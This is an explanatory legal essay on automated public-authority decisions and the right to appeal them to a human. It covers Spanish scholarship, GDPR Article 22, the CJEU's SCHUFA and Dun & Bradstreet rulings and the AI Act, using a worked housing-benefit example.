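# The right to appeal an automated administrative decision to a human before going to court

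## Automated administrative decisions and the routes for challenging them

Public authorities make decisions about individuals, such as how much tax someone owes, whether a family gets a benefit, or whether a driver has to pay a fine. Traditionally an official made each of these decisions, and someone who disagreed could often ask the administration to reconsider before going to court, which is called an administrative appeal. Authorities now automate some decisions so that no official looks at the individual case, and an appeal may be the first time a human considers it. Legislators differ on whether the person affected should have a guaranteed right to such an appeal, and on whether a human has to decide it.

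Ferrari Zumbini (2026) compared eleven legal systems, including those of Germany, Spain, China and the United States, in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*. Public bodies in all eleven were found to use automation, mainly for data analysis and inspections. Fully automated decisions are still relatively uncommon, but authorities that automate a whole procedure can process very large numbers of cases. According to Cerrillo Martínez (2026), in the administrative law manual chapter *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente*, a Spanish centre set up under a 2007 order has automatically processed more than twenty million speeding reports.

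### Automated and assisted decisions

The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024) mainly uses "administrative decision" to mean a measure that a public authority takes about one or more particular individuals. (The Council is a human rights organisation that includes nearly every European state and is separate from the European Union.) Examples include decisions about building permits, school places, pensions and tax assessments. The term also covers decisions by a private company that exercises public powers. People have reason to contest adverse decisions, which are those that refuse, withdraw or reduce something, or impose a payment or a penalty.

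Much of what authorities do with software falls outside this definition. For example, a tax agency might use a model to choose which firms to inspect. The choice may matter a great deal to the firms, but it is a preliminary step. In *Informe nacional de España*, a report on Spanish law, Huergo Lora points out that a person cannot separately appeal even the opening of a penalty procedure, so the firm has to wait to appeal the final decision.

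In an automated decision, a computer system produces the outcome and no official takes part in the individual case. Spain is unusual in having a similar definition in statute. In an assisted decision, a system proposes, scores or drafts the outcome, and an official looks at the file and signs before the decision is sent. In both cases, people write the software and choose the data sources, and the authority is responsible for the result.

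In Spain, assisted decisions are more common than automated ones. Typically a program drafts the decision, an official approves or changes it, and the file keeps no trace of the draft. Huergo Lora regards the program as legally irrelevant, because a decision is lawful if it fits the law and the facts, however the official arrived at it. That seems right about lawfulness, but the person affected may still doubt that a human has really considered her case, since approving a draft takes much less effort than writing a different decision. People also tend to accept a system's output even when other information contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. Huergo Lora acknowledges the difficulty and notes that it is an open question whether the legal rules for automated decisions should also cover systems that merely influence the official.

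### Written rules and learned patterns

The word "algorithm" covers two different sorts of program. The first applies a legal rule that a programmer has translated into code. If the amount of a grant depends on income and number of children, for example, an official or another computer enters the applicant's details and the program returns the amount. Such programs have existed for decades, and hardly anyone used to call them artificial intelligence.

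A learned model uses a rule derived from data rather than one written by a person. Suppose a city wants to find illegal tourist flats but cannot inspect thousands of homes. Its developers apply a mathematical procedure to a large set of past cases to find the features that tended to go together with violations. When the city later enters the details of a new address, the model estimates how likely a violation is.

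Whether a program learns, and whether an official takes part, are separate matters. Huergo Lora sorts Spanish practice along both lines:

| | Program applies rules someone entered | Program applies patterns learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| An official decides | Case-management software that drafts decisions | Predictions of likely violations, used to direct inspections |
| No official takes part | "Robots" that issue decisions | Not in use, for now |

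In Spain, administrative decisions made without human involvement come from fairly simple programs, while sophisticated models are mostly used to advise human decision-makers. This could change, since a 2023 decree-law in Extremadura already allows the regional administration to use AI systems to make decisions.

Even simple programs make mistakes, and they repeat them. If a programmer misreads a pension rule, the program miscalculates every pension to which that rule applies. Something like this happened with Alfa Premium, the system that Spain's social security administration uses to process retirement pensions. Before it was introduced, newly retired workers went months without income while officials processed their files. The system ended that wait, but faulty programming made it miscalculate some pensions, and appeals corrected them. Huergo Lora knows of no other such case in Spain,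 but the use of these systems often leaves no trace in the file, so the lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that errors are rare.

The type of program also affects how easily anyone can check a result. An official who doubts an automated tax assessment can apply the rule by hand and compare. This does not work when one person's outcome depends on everyone else's. Under a 2015 law, Italy used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools by combining their ranking with their preferences. The system sent some highly ranked teachers far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got their first choice (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*). A teacher could not work out what had gone wrong from only her own application and the published criteria. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted the use of algorithms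 in general but annulled the assignments because the authorities had not made the software's criteria public and had provided no meaningful human supervision during or after the process.

### Bound and discretionary powers

A power is bound when the law allows only one correct outcome once the facts are known. If a statute grants a benefit to every household below an income limit, an authority that finds a household below the limit has to pay. A power is discretionary when the authority may choose among several lawful outcomes. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) describes this as some latitude to choose the decision the authority finds most appropriate. For example, two officials balancing public health against personal freedom during an epidemic can accept the same forecast of infections and still reach different decisions, both lawful, because they give different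 weight to liberty.

Authorities automate bound powers far more often than discretionary ones because a programmer can only encode a rule that exists. Huergo Lora argues that automating a discretionary power moves the discretion to the writing of the software, when programmers have to settle in advance, out of public view, choices that the legislature meant an authority to make case by case. Not everyone agrees that discretionary powers should be left to humans. Cerrillo Martínez reports that another Spanish scholar, Andrés Boix, thinks they are where artificial intelligence has most to contribute.

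A bound decision, in which the rule leaves nothing to choose, can still be disputed. Someone has to establish the facts and decide which legal category they belong to, and most of the doubts in bound cases arise at that stage.

A woman who rents a flat applies online for a housing benefit, which the law grants to households with an income below a fixed limit. The authority's program looks up her household in the population register. The register still lists her adult son, who moved out eight months ago. The program adds his wages to hers, finds the total above the limit and issues a refusal without any official having seen the application.

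The program applied the right rule to an out-of-date fact. The decision involves no discretion, since she would get the benefit automatically if the register listed her household correctly. She needs somebody who will accept evidence that the register is wrong, such as her son's new lease, and who has the authority to act on it.

### Appeals inside the administration, and courts

The first possible route for someone refused by an automated decision is reconsideration, an administrative appeal decided by the same body that made the refusal. That body already has the file and can correct a plain mistake quickly, but it is judging its own work. A hierarchical appeal goes to a higher body, which is further removed from the original decision but still part of the administration. Most countries also have an ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints about public authorities but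 usually issues only an opinion or a recommendation.

Administrative decisions can also be challenged in court. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2004)20* (2004) defines judicial review as a tribunal's examination of whether an administrative act is lawful, together with the measures that follow from its finding. In many countries, a rule known as exhaustion requires the applicant to use the administrative appeal first, and a court will refuse to hear her if she has not. The Council of Europe's member states accept this rule in principle, provided the appeal does not take excessively long. The Council of Europe adds in its handbook that a request for internal review should suspend the time limit for going to court. Otherwise, someone who waits for the authority's answer could lose the right to sue.

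The requirement to exhaust administrative appeals before going to court is sometimes an obstacle for citizens. The argument for having an administrative stage is that it can offer things many courts cannot.

An internal appeal can examine the merits of a decision, whereas some courts review only whether the authority stayed within the law. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2001)9* (2001) provides that internal reviews may also consider expediency, meaning whether a lawful decision was a sensible one. Suppose a housing scheme has a hardship clause that lets the authority pay a household slightly above the limit. The official deciding the appeal could conclude that the applicant deserves the payment, while a court confined to legality could find only that refusing her was permissible. Where courts cannot examine the merits or replace a discretionary decision, the Council of Europe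 makes the authority itself responsible for correcting shortcomings.

A reviewing officer can also replace the decision, for example by granting the benefit. A court may be able only to quash an unlawful decision and, if necessary, send the case back for a new one, which is the minimum the Council of Europe asks of courts. An applicant who wins in court could then have to wait for another decision, perhaps made by the same program using the same register. In a fresh review, the officer looks again at the facts, law and merits, and may replace the original decision with a new one.

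The administrative route also tends to be simpler, quicker and cheaper, which matters a good deal when the sum at stake is a few months' rent.

The size of these advantages depends on the country. Some courts examine the merits, and the Council of Europe now holds that everyone should be able to obtain judicial review of both merits and legality. Under its 2004 recommendation, courts should also be able to examine all the relevant factual issues. In a country that meets that standard, a judge could establish for herself that the son had moved out. The applicant would then prefer an administrative appeal mostly to save time and money.

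The appeal also has a weakness, because the human reviewer may not be independent of the authority that made the decision. In one housing-benefit case, a London borough refused to pay Ms Tsfayo backdated benefits, rejecting her claim that she had never received its letters about renewal. She appealed to a review board of the same borough and lost, and the High Court then refused judicial review. In *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of her right to a fair hearing because the board was not independent of the authority whose decision she was challenging. The case involved no automation, but a human who reviews an automated decision from inside the administration can lack independence in the same way. This is why the Council of Europe treats judicial review as the ultimate guarantee, even where other remedies come first.

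### Four points at which a human can enter

In the housing case, there are four moments at which a person could become involved:

1. Before the decision. An official checks the refusal before the authority sends it. If the check is real, the result is an assisted decision and no longer an automated one.
2. At the applicant's request, during the procedure. The authority tells her that it is about to refuse, or that a computer is handling her application, and she asks for a person to deal with it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, uses the phrase "human intervention", meaning the involvement of a person with authority to change an automated outcome.
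3. On administrative appeal. The refusal has gone out, she contests it, and a reviewing officer looks at the son's lease.
4. In court. A judge examines the refusal, or the outcome of the appeal.

A human check before the decision takes up an official's time in every case, including the great majority that nobody would have disputed. At every later point, a human reviews the case only if the applicant acts. She must first realise that the refusal rests on a mistake, so an applicant who assumes the computer must be right will not get a human review. An applicant who does challenge the refusal may also have to live without the money while she argues about it.

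The Council of Europe's handbook, which is not binding, supports a right to request human review of decisions that rest on algorithmic systems, whether or not an official took part. For administrative penalties, it also calls for meaningful human involvement before or after the decision, depending on the nature of the decision. The human review must not be biased, with officials confirming every automated penalty by default or cancelling every one. If a reviewer finds that the system got a penalty wrong, the authority should have to improve the system so that it does not repeat the mistake.

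## Whether a human should decide first, decide on appeal, or neither

Some legal scholars want the law to guarantee that an official makes certain decisions from the start. Others accept automated decisions as long as the person affected can appeal to a human, and some doubt that adding a human makes decisions any better. Part of the dispute is about what computers can do, and some claims scholars made a few years ago are no longer true.

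### Decisions reserved for people

Juli Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, argues for a "reserve of humanity", a rule that only people may exercise discretionary powers. He compares it to the Spanish rule that keeps some public powers for career civil servants, whose protected status helps them resist pressure from politicians and private interests. Software could advise the official but could replace her only if a statute expressly allowed and justified the exception. Germany already has a similar ban. Ponce Solé accepts full automation of bound powers, which leave the official no discretion, except where the law entitles the person affected to a hearing before the decision, because someone must then consider what that person says.

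The argument rests on the right to good administration, which European Union law recognises and which Spain's Supreme Court has found implicit in the Spanish constitution. This right includes a duty of care, which requires an authority to collect the information it needs, give each relevant factor due weight, ignore irrelevant ones and explain the result. Ponce Solé thinks an official with discretion must always look for the best decision in the case before her, and so rejects the traditional view among Spanish lawyers that discretion is freedom to choose among options that are equally acceptable in law.

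Under English law, an authority with discretion may follow a general policy, but it must remain willing to listen to someone who claims that her case is different. A program that applies written rules cannot do this, because its designers settled the answer before anyone applied. English lawyers call this fettering a discretion. Spain's Supreme Court reached a comparable result in 2015, when it annulled part of a decree on medicine prices. A statute had left the administration discretion over certain price revisions, but the decree had turned them into an automatic calculation from a single parameter.

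Ponce Solé separately objects that learned models lack empathy, by which he means the capacity to understand another person's difficulties, share her feelings and adapt to her. He also argues that they cannot perform abduction, Charles Sanders Peirce's term for reasoning from a puzzling fact to the explanation that would best account for it. For example, a housing officer might notice that an adult son supposedly lives in a one-bedroom flat while his employer has an address for him in another city, and guess that he has moved out. Finally, he objects that many learned models are opaque, and that an authority acts arbitrarily if it cannot give reasons for a discretionary decision.

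Eduardo Gamero Casado, whom Ponce Solé quotes as an opponent, sees no objection in principle to automating discretion. Discretion lets an authority adapt to circumstances, and Gamero thinks designing a good system may sometimes be the best way to adapt. This works for circumstances the designers foresaw, but in others someone has to be able to depart from the system's answer. The jurist Ivo Pilving, commenting on an Estonian bill, would make departing from it a duty whenever fairness requires.

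The point about empathy has attracted sharper criticism. Tahirí Moreno (2023) argues in *El principio de presunción de falibilidad de las decisiones algorítmicas desfavorables* that nobody in Spain has a legal right to an empathetic decision, because officials must follow the law rather than their moral feelings. Huergo Lora adds that "empathy" can be a euphemism for a favour done under political or personal pressure, which an automated system might have prevented. Ponce Solé anticipates part of this criticism by distinguishing empathy from sympathy, since an official can understand an applicant and still refuse her.

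Tahirí Moreno's reply also seems to need more argument. If a benefit has a hardship clause, the applicant's illness is a legally relevant fact, and an official who overlooks it breaks the law. The law requires her to notice the illness and give it weight, but it is much less clear that she has to share the applicant's feelings about it.

### What AI systems can now do

Ponce Solé wrote most of this in 2023 and said he was describing the technology of the time, though he did not expect it to change in the short or medium term. He repeats the claims about empathy and abduction in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (2025).

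The claim about abduction is now wrong. An AI system in late 2026 can read the applicant's letter and her son's lease, see that the lease contradicts the population register, suggest that the register is out of date and ask for the document that would settle the question. AI systems reason the same way when they trace a software failure to its cause.

Current AI models can also weigh an unusual case, at least in the sense that matters to the duty of care. Given a file and a hardship clause, a model can identify that the applicant is caring for a dying parent, explain why this bears on the clause and draft a decision that takes it into account. An applicant whose circumstances get their proper weight has received what the duty of care requires, even if the model is only imitating empathy, as Ponce Solé would say, because machines do not fall ill, grow old or die.

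None of this shows how often a model gets unusual files right or how easily a false story misleads it, so an authority would have to measure both before relying on a model. The explanation a model writes is also not always a true account of how it reached its answer. This matters little in a bound decision, because anyone can compare the stated reasons with the facts and the law, but it matters more in a discretionary decision, where several outcomes are lawful and a reviewer has little besides the reasons to check.

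The programs that issue decisions are mostly simple and have none of these abilities. The one that refused the housing benefit cannot take a lease as input. The objection that a machine cannot weigh an unusual case is therefore still a good one against most automated decisions, but an authority could meet it by buying better software.

Other reasons for wanting a human involved would remain however much the software improved. One is that people have an interest in being heard. Ponce Solé reads the right to a hearing as a right to have a person consider one's arguments and answer them. Another reason is that somebody should be accountable for the decision. The legal scholar McCann, whom Ponce Solé cites, fears that officials will hide behind the machine's output and stop taking responsibility for it.

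The authority is legally responsible anyway. Huergo Lora notes that a Spanish administration must compensate people for damage they had no duty to bear, whether or not it used a computer. But compensation is no substitute for an official who has looked at the file, can explain the refusal and has the power to withdraw it. People need such an official mainly when they object to a decision, since few successful applicants will ask who is responsible for it. These arguments therefore support having a human decide on appeal more than having one decide first.

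### A right to contest the result

The American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend something close to this in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They observe that American proposals for regulating AI mostly concern checks on whole systems before anyone uses them. They want individuals to have a right to challenge particular decisions as well, modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that the state must follow fair procedures before it deprives someone of something important. Legislators could specify the steps of a challenge or set only a general standard, and they could provide just a procedure or also give people substantive rights to rely on.

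Substantive rights would help the housing applicant considerably. If she has only a right to complain, an official can reply that the program worked as designed. If the law also forbids refusals based on outdated household data, the lease should win her case. She also needs to know what to contest. She would be puzzled if she were told only that her household income is too high, but would see the mistake at once if the letter listed the wages counted.

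Even a well-designed right to contest a decision requires the applicant to start the process, and those who are too ill to do so, or who cannot understand official letters, are often the people the benefit is meant to help.

### Treating refusals as provisional

Tahirí Moreno would shift this burden to the authority. Under his proposal, the law would presume every adverse automated decision to be mistaken, and the decision would have no effect until an official had examined it. Suppose a thousand people apply for a grant and the program finds that nine hundred qualify. Those nine hundred get their grants immediately, without human involvement. The other hundred files go to an official, who can award the grant if the program made a mistake. If she also finds that the applicant doesn't qualify, she has to set out the facts and legal grounds for refusing, and the applicant gets a hearing. The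 proposal covers only bound powers. Tahirí Moreno would leave discretionary decisions about people's rights to humans because of the duty to give reasons, not because of empathy.

His main example is BOSCO, a program that a Spanish ministry developed and that electricity suppliers use to check who qualifies for a discounted tariff. According to Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, BOSCO always rejected widowed people on low incomes, even though they qualified. In their letters, the suppliers usually explained little more than that they could not check the applicant's income.

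A Spanish court took a milder view in 2021, holding that such cases were not refusals because the applicant could still send in documents. Tahirí Moreno thinks that under his presumption probably nobody would have lost the discount unjustly. This assumes that officials make no mistakes, but an official would at least have had a chance to notice that every low-income widow was failing.

The proposal misdescribes supervised machine learning. Tahirí Moreno would allow machine learning only if it is "supervised", arguing that people fix the possible answers in advance and can easily check the results. But developers train a supervised model on past cases with known answers, and the resulting model can be as hard to explain as any other. The presumption makes most sense for rule-based programs, where an official can redo the calculation by hand.

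Separating favourable decisions from adverse ones is also harder than it looks. A building permit that benefits the owner may harm a neighbour. When a school has more applicants than places, admitting one child means turning away another. If a program grants a family a benefit by mistake, the agency may demand repayment two years later, after the family has spent the money.

### Judging the decision by its result

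Huergo Lora judges a decision by its fit with the facts and the law, and so considers the attention to the machine largely misplaced. An environmental authority may use drones, chemical analysis or AI to find out who is polluting a river. These are all ways of establishing facts, which the polluter can dispute in the usual way. The authority may use AI to prepare a fine, but it can never defend the fine by saying that the AI proposed it. On this view, ordinary appeals are enough. They corrected the pension system's miscalculations just as they had corrected mistakes that people made by hand.

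Ponce Solé names Huergo Lora among the scholars who see no great problem in using AI for discretionary decisions. But in his later report on Spain, Huergo Lora would let AI supply information for such decisions but not make them. The two men would automate much the same decisions in practice, though they disagree about whether the law needs a special prohibition and whether the human element is a benefit in itself.

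Huergo Lora sees advantages in removing it. Spain's social security system now distributes files across the country according to workload, which stops provincial offices from developing their own interpretations of the law. He also warns that if courts annul decisions for breaches of elaborate safeguards, officials will avoid AI altogether, and the public will lose the gains in speed.

The problem with this position is that an unlawful decision stays in force until somebody notices. When an official handled each application, a person had at least one chance to see that something was wrong. Automation removes that chance, so errors an official might have noticed are left to be corrected on appeal, even if the legal form of the appeal stays the same. Huergo Lora does worry about programs that impose rigid rules found in no law and prevent officials from responding to what people tell them.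 He would therefore automate only where the law leaves no room for individual judgement. But the housing benefit meets that condition, and the refusal was still wrong.

### Whether a human improves the decision

Most of these proposals assume that a human who looks at the file will usually improve the outcome, but Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, doubts this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He writes about American government and mainly about machine-learning models, but one of his examples is close to the housing case. Catherine Taylor, in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

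Huq thinks stories like this mislead, because they show the errors that a reviewer corrects and leave out the ones she introduces. He would look at the total number of wrong decisions. His evidence comes from criminal justice. From 2005, the US Supreme Court allowed federal judges to depart from sentencing guidelines that had bound them, and differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Studies found that probation officers' predictions became less accurate when they overrode statistical estimates of the risk of reoffending. Review also uses resources. Huq borrows the phrase "undue process" for procedure that does more harm than good.

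He still objects if review is limited to refusals. Undeserving applicants will appeal too, reviewers cannot always tell them from deserving ones, and paying the wrong person may mean that a needier one goes without. He also expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. That last objection does not apply to Tahirí Moreno's proposal, which sends every refusal to an official whether or not the applicant does anything.

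The American evidence fits the housing case badly. A probation officer who overrides a risk score replaces one prediction with another, often without any new fact that could settle the matter, while an official who reads the son's lease learns something the program did not have. The housing case also counts against Huq's argument that unexpected facts rarely matter when the law lists the relevant ones in advance, because household membership is on the list and the program still got it wrong.

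He is also unpersuaded by the interest in being heard. Appearing before a powerful stranger who judges you in a few minutes can be humiliating, and some claimants may prefer a machine that does not judge them. The demand for human review might be little more than an aesthetic preference that our children will not share. This seems right as an argument against compulsory interviews, but it has less force against an optional appeal, since people who prefer the machine need not appeal.

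Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Authorities would audit it and fix its faults for everyone, whereas appeals fix one case at a time. Huq says the details need more work. He would also not let machines make decisions with an ethical element, which brings his position closer to Ponce Solé's.

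However, improving the system by next year does not help someone pay this year's rent. The authority may also not find out that the register is out of date unless someone tells it, for example through an appeal. Huq concedes that individual reviews may help to diagnose faults in a system.

### The housing benefit under each approach

This comparison uses Tahirí Moreno's numbers of a thousand applications, nine hundred grants and a hundred refusals. The other figures are assumptions chosen to make the comparison easy: ten of the refusals are wrong, an official needs an hour to examine a file at any stage, and twenty of the refused applicants appeal.

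| Approach | What happens to the applicant | Officials' time |
|---|---|---|
| An official makes every decision (the reserve of humanity, if the benefit were discretionary) | An official reads her application before anyone refuses it | 1,000 hours |
| Automation with a human hearing before refusal (the reserve of humanity, where the law provides for a hearing) | The authority warns her, and an official considers her reply | 1 hour per reply |
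| A right to contest before a human | The refusal takes effect, and an official reads the lease if she appeals | 20 hours |
| A presumption that refusals are mistaken | The refusal has no effect until an official has checked it and heard her | 100 hours, plus any later appeals |
| Ordinary appeals only | The same appeal as against any other refusal | 20 hours |
| A well-calibrated system | No human review of her own case; the authority audits and repairs the program | Depends on the audit |

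The right to contest costs the same here as relying on ordinary appeals. The two would differ in a country where ordinary appeals were weak or another computer could decide them.

Having an official decide first is the most expensive approach, and it does not necessarily help the applicant. An official looking at the same register will see the son's name, add his wages and refuse. An official who checks the refusal under the presumption will uphold it until the applicant has her hearing and produces the lease. Without asking her, an official can catch mistakes in the program, such as a misread rule, but not a mistake in the data that only she knows about.

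How much staff time an appeal takes per corrected mistake depends on who uses it. If wrongly refused households appeal at the same rate as everyone else, two of the ten appeal, and the authority spends twenty hours correcting two mistakes. That is ten hours each, the same as under the presumption, which at best corrects all ten in a hundred hours. If half of the wrongly refused households appeal and the total number of appeals stays at twenty, each correction takes only four hours, but five households still go without their benefit. Appeals therefore take less time per correction only to the extent that people can tell when a refusal is wrong, which is a strong reason to make authorities explain their refusals properly.

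The case for an audit gets stronger as the number of applications grows. With a hundred thousand applications and the same proportions, there would be ten thousand refusals, and checking them all would take about six officials a year. Checking a random sample of four hundred would take four hundred hours and give the error rate to within about three percentage points. It would also identify roughly forty of the thousand households that the program had wrongly refused. The other 960 or so would have to appeal, or wait until the authority had found the cause and reopened their files.

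## The right to human intervention in European Union law

European Union law has no general code for how national authorities decide individual cases, and it leaves administrative appeals to the member states. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied to companies and public authorities since May 2018, is the closest it comes to a right to a human decision. The woman refused housing benefit could rely on it, but how much it gives her depends on a dispute over a few words missing from its text.

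### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this provision in December 2023. The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

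The Court listed three conditions that must all be met: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effect must be legal or similarly significant. The housing refusal seems to meet all three, since no official looked at the application and the applicant lost money that the law entitles her to.

Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a company that receives an automated tax assessment cannot use it. Some lawyers also read it more narrowly in light of recital 71, an explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble that refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. The lawyer Thomas Helbing argues in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that even a simple if-then program can fall under Article 22, because the test is whether a human is absent, not how complex the program is, but that the program must evaluate personal aspects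 at least minimally. A program that adds up a household's income probably meets this requirement, since the recital mentions a person's economic situation. It is less clear whether a program that issues speeding fines from a camera reading and a number plate does.

The word "solely" excludes decisions that an official makes with the help of an automated system, at least when the official plays a real part in them. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the official must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

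In SCHUFA, the CJEU addressed another way of avoiding the rule by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender does not know how the credit agency calculated the score and the agency could say it made no decision.

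If a city buys fraud-risk scores from a contractor and stops the benefits of nearly everyone who scores above a certain level, the contractor's score would be an automated decision under SCHUFA, even though a city official signs every letter. The Court's reasoning relied on there being three parties, so it is less clear what happens when one authority both calculates the score and makes the decision. The judgment does not create a separate administrative appeal against the score, but the claimant gets GDPR rights against whoever produced it and an argument to use when she appeals the final decision.

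### Three exceptions with different safeguards

Article 22(2) permits automated decisions in three situations:

- (a) the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- (b) EU or national law authorises it, and that law also lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- (c) the person has explicitly consented.

Public authorities rely mostly on Article 22(2)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which permits automated decisions authorised by EU or member state law with suitable safeguards. The exceptions for contracts and consent rarely fit, because a tax assessment is not a contract and someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent cannot freely refuse consent. If the decision uses health data, as many disability benefit decisions do, Article 22(4) requires suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that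 serves a substantial public interest.

When an automated decision relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) requires the controller (the body that decides why and how to use the data) to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. It does not extend these rights to decisions authorised by law under Article 22(2)(b). An applicant whom a government turns down by computer therefore lacks the express right to a human that a phone company's customer has, and is entitled instead to whatever "suitable measures" her national legislature has chosen.

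The minimum applies to favourable decisions as well. The EU's earlier data protection directive waived the safeguards when a decision gave the person what she had asked for. The law firm Bird & Bird suggests in a guide that the GDPR dropped this waiver because a lender could offer a loan on harsh terms and claim that it had granted the request. An authority could likewise award a benefit at too low a rate, so a safeguard that applied only to refusals would miss some of the people who need it.

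### Whether national law must provide a human

Read literally, the GDPR does not require a national law that authorises automated decisions under Article 22(2)(b) to provide for human intervention. Article 22(3) requires it for the exceptions in points (a) and (c) but does not mention (b), and the omission was probably deliberate because (b) sits between the two. Recital 71 includes human intervention among the safeguards for all automated decisions, but under CJEU case law a recital is not binding and cannot override the article it explains. On this reading, a national legislature could choose other measures, such as regular audits. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that suitable measures "may include" human intervention, which is consistent with this reading.

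Treating the state differently is also defensible because people can already challenge public authorities through administrative appeals and courts, which they usually cannot do with a phone company. These routes vary so much between countries that the EU had grounds not to regulate the details.

The broader reading relies on the recital's sentence on safeguards, which begins "in any case". The CJEU adopted this reading in SCHUFA. The Court listed what a national law must contain under exception (b): sound statistical methods, measures to reduce and correct errors, data security and protection against discrimination. It added that the measures include "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision.

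This is strong but not conclusive support. The passage is in the Court's reasoning, not its formal ruling, and the Court did not need it to answer the German court's question of whether a score is a decision. The case also concerned a private company, and no public authority was there to argue that its ordinary appeals were enough.

Even so, the broader reading now seems better. A national court following the literal reading would have to explain why the CJEU was wrong about the provision in dispute. Lawyers who use recital 71 to narrow the first paragraph of Article 22 can hardly object when others use it to read more into the second. The literal reading also gives people the weakest protection against the state, which they cannot avoid by going to a competitor.

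A legislature that authorises automated decisions without providing for human intervention takes a legal risk. The CJEU described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. If the authorising law is inadequate, the authority has broken that prohibition, even if the applicant never objected to the automation and refusing the application was correct. The applicant can raise the breach on appeal, although national law mostly determines whether the refusal is then set aside. France and Finland allow certain decisions to be automated only if they can be appealed to a human, while Spain relies on its ordinary appeals.

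### Whether an ordinary appeal is enough

If the broader reading is right, an administrative appeal decided by a person can meet most of the GDPR's requirements. The intervention has to come "on the part of the controller". Reconsideration fits those words exactly, because the authority that issued the refusal reviews it. A hierarchical appeal fits less well when the higher body is a separate controller, though it would be odd to reject a reviewer for being too independent. Judicial review alone would not be enough, because a court is not part of the controller. An appeal decided by a second AI system would not be enough either, even if its decisions were good, because the intervention must be human.

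The European guidelines also expect the reviewer to assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds, such as the son's lease. Confirming that the program ran correctly is not enough.

The GDPR contains few procedural rules. A controller normally has one month to tell someone what it has done about a request, may extend this by two months, and usually cannot charge a fee. Article 22 does not suspend the refusal in the meantime or stop the time limit for going to court. Someone who writes to the authority asking for "human intervention" without realising that she must also file a formal appeal could lose the right to appeal while she waits for an answer.

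### The explanation needed to contest a decision

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her showed that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received meaningful information about the logic involved, which Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees for decisions under Article 22. The agency gave her no further information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

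The CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a genuine right to an explanation of how the procedure worked and of its result. The main purpose of this right is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, since they cannot properly contest a decision they do not understand. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to see which of their data the system used and how. The Court suggested that telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be sufficient.

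For the housing applicant, one sentence would do: without your adult son's wages, your household would have been below the limit.

However, the authority might refuse to disclose the wages because they are her son's personal data. A software supplier might similarly claim that its program is a trade secret. In both cases, the controller must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the judgment does not mention officials who decide administrative appeals. Unless the purchase contract gives the authority the right to inspect the program, its own reviewing officer may know less about the refusal than a judge later would.

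The judgment also leaves a timing problem, because people must request this explanation and the month allowed for answering can use up much or all of the time for an appeal. CK waited more than five years after the 2019 ruling to learn what it entitled her to. An explanation in the refusal letter would be far more useful.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, imposes duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

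Article 14 requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the authority that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties concern the system as a whole. For example, an overseer might notice that refusals have doubled in a week. Article 14 does not give an applicant the right to make an overseer reopen a file.

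Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers decisions that an official makes with the system's help, which usually fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

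Neither article creates an appeal. A person can complain to the market surveillance authority, which checks whether systems comply with the Act, but its role is not to decide whether she should have received the benefit.

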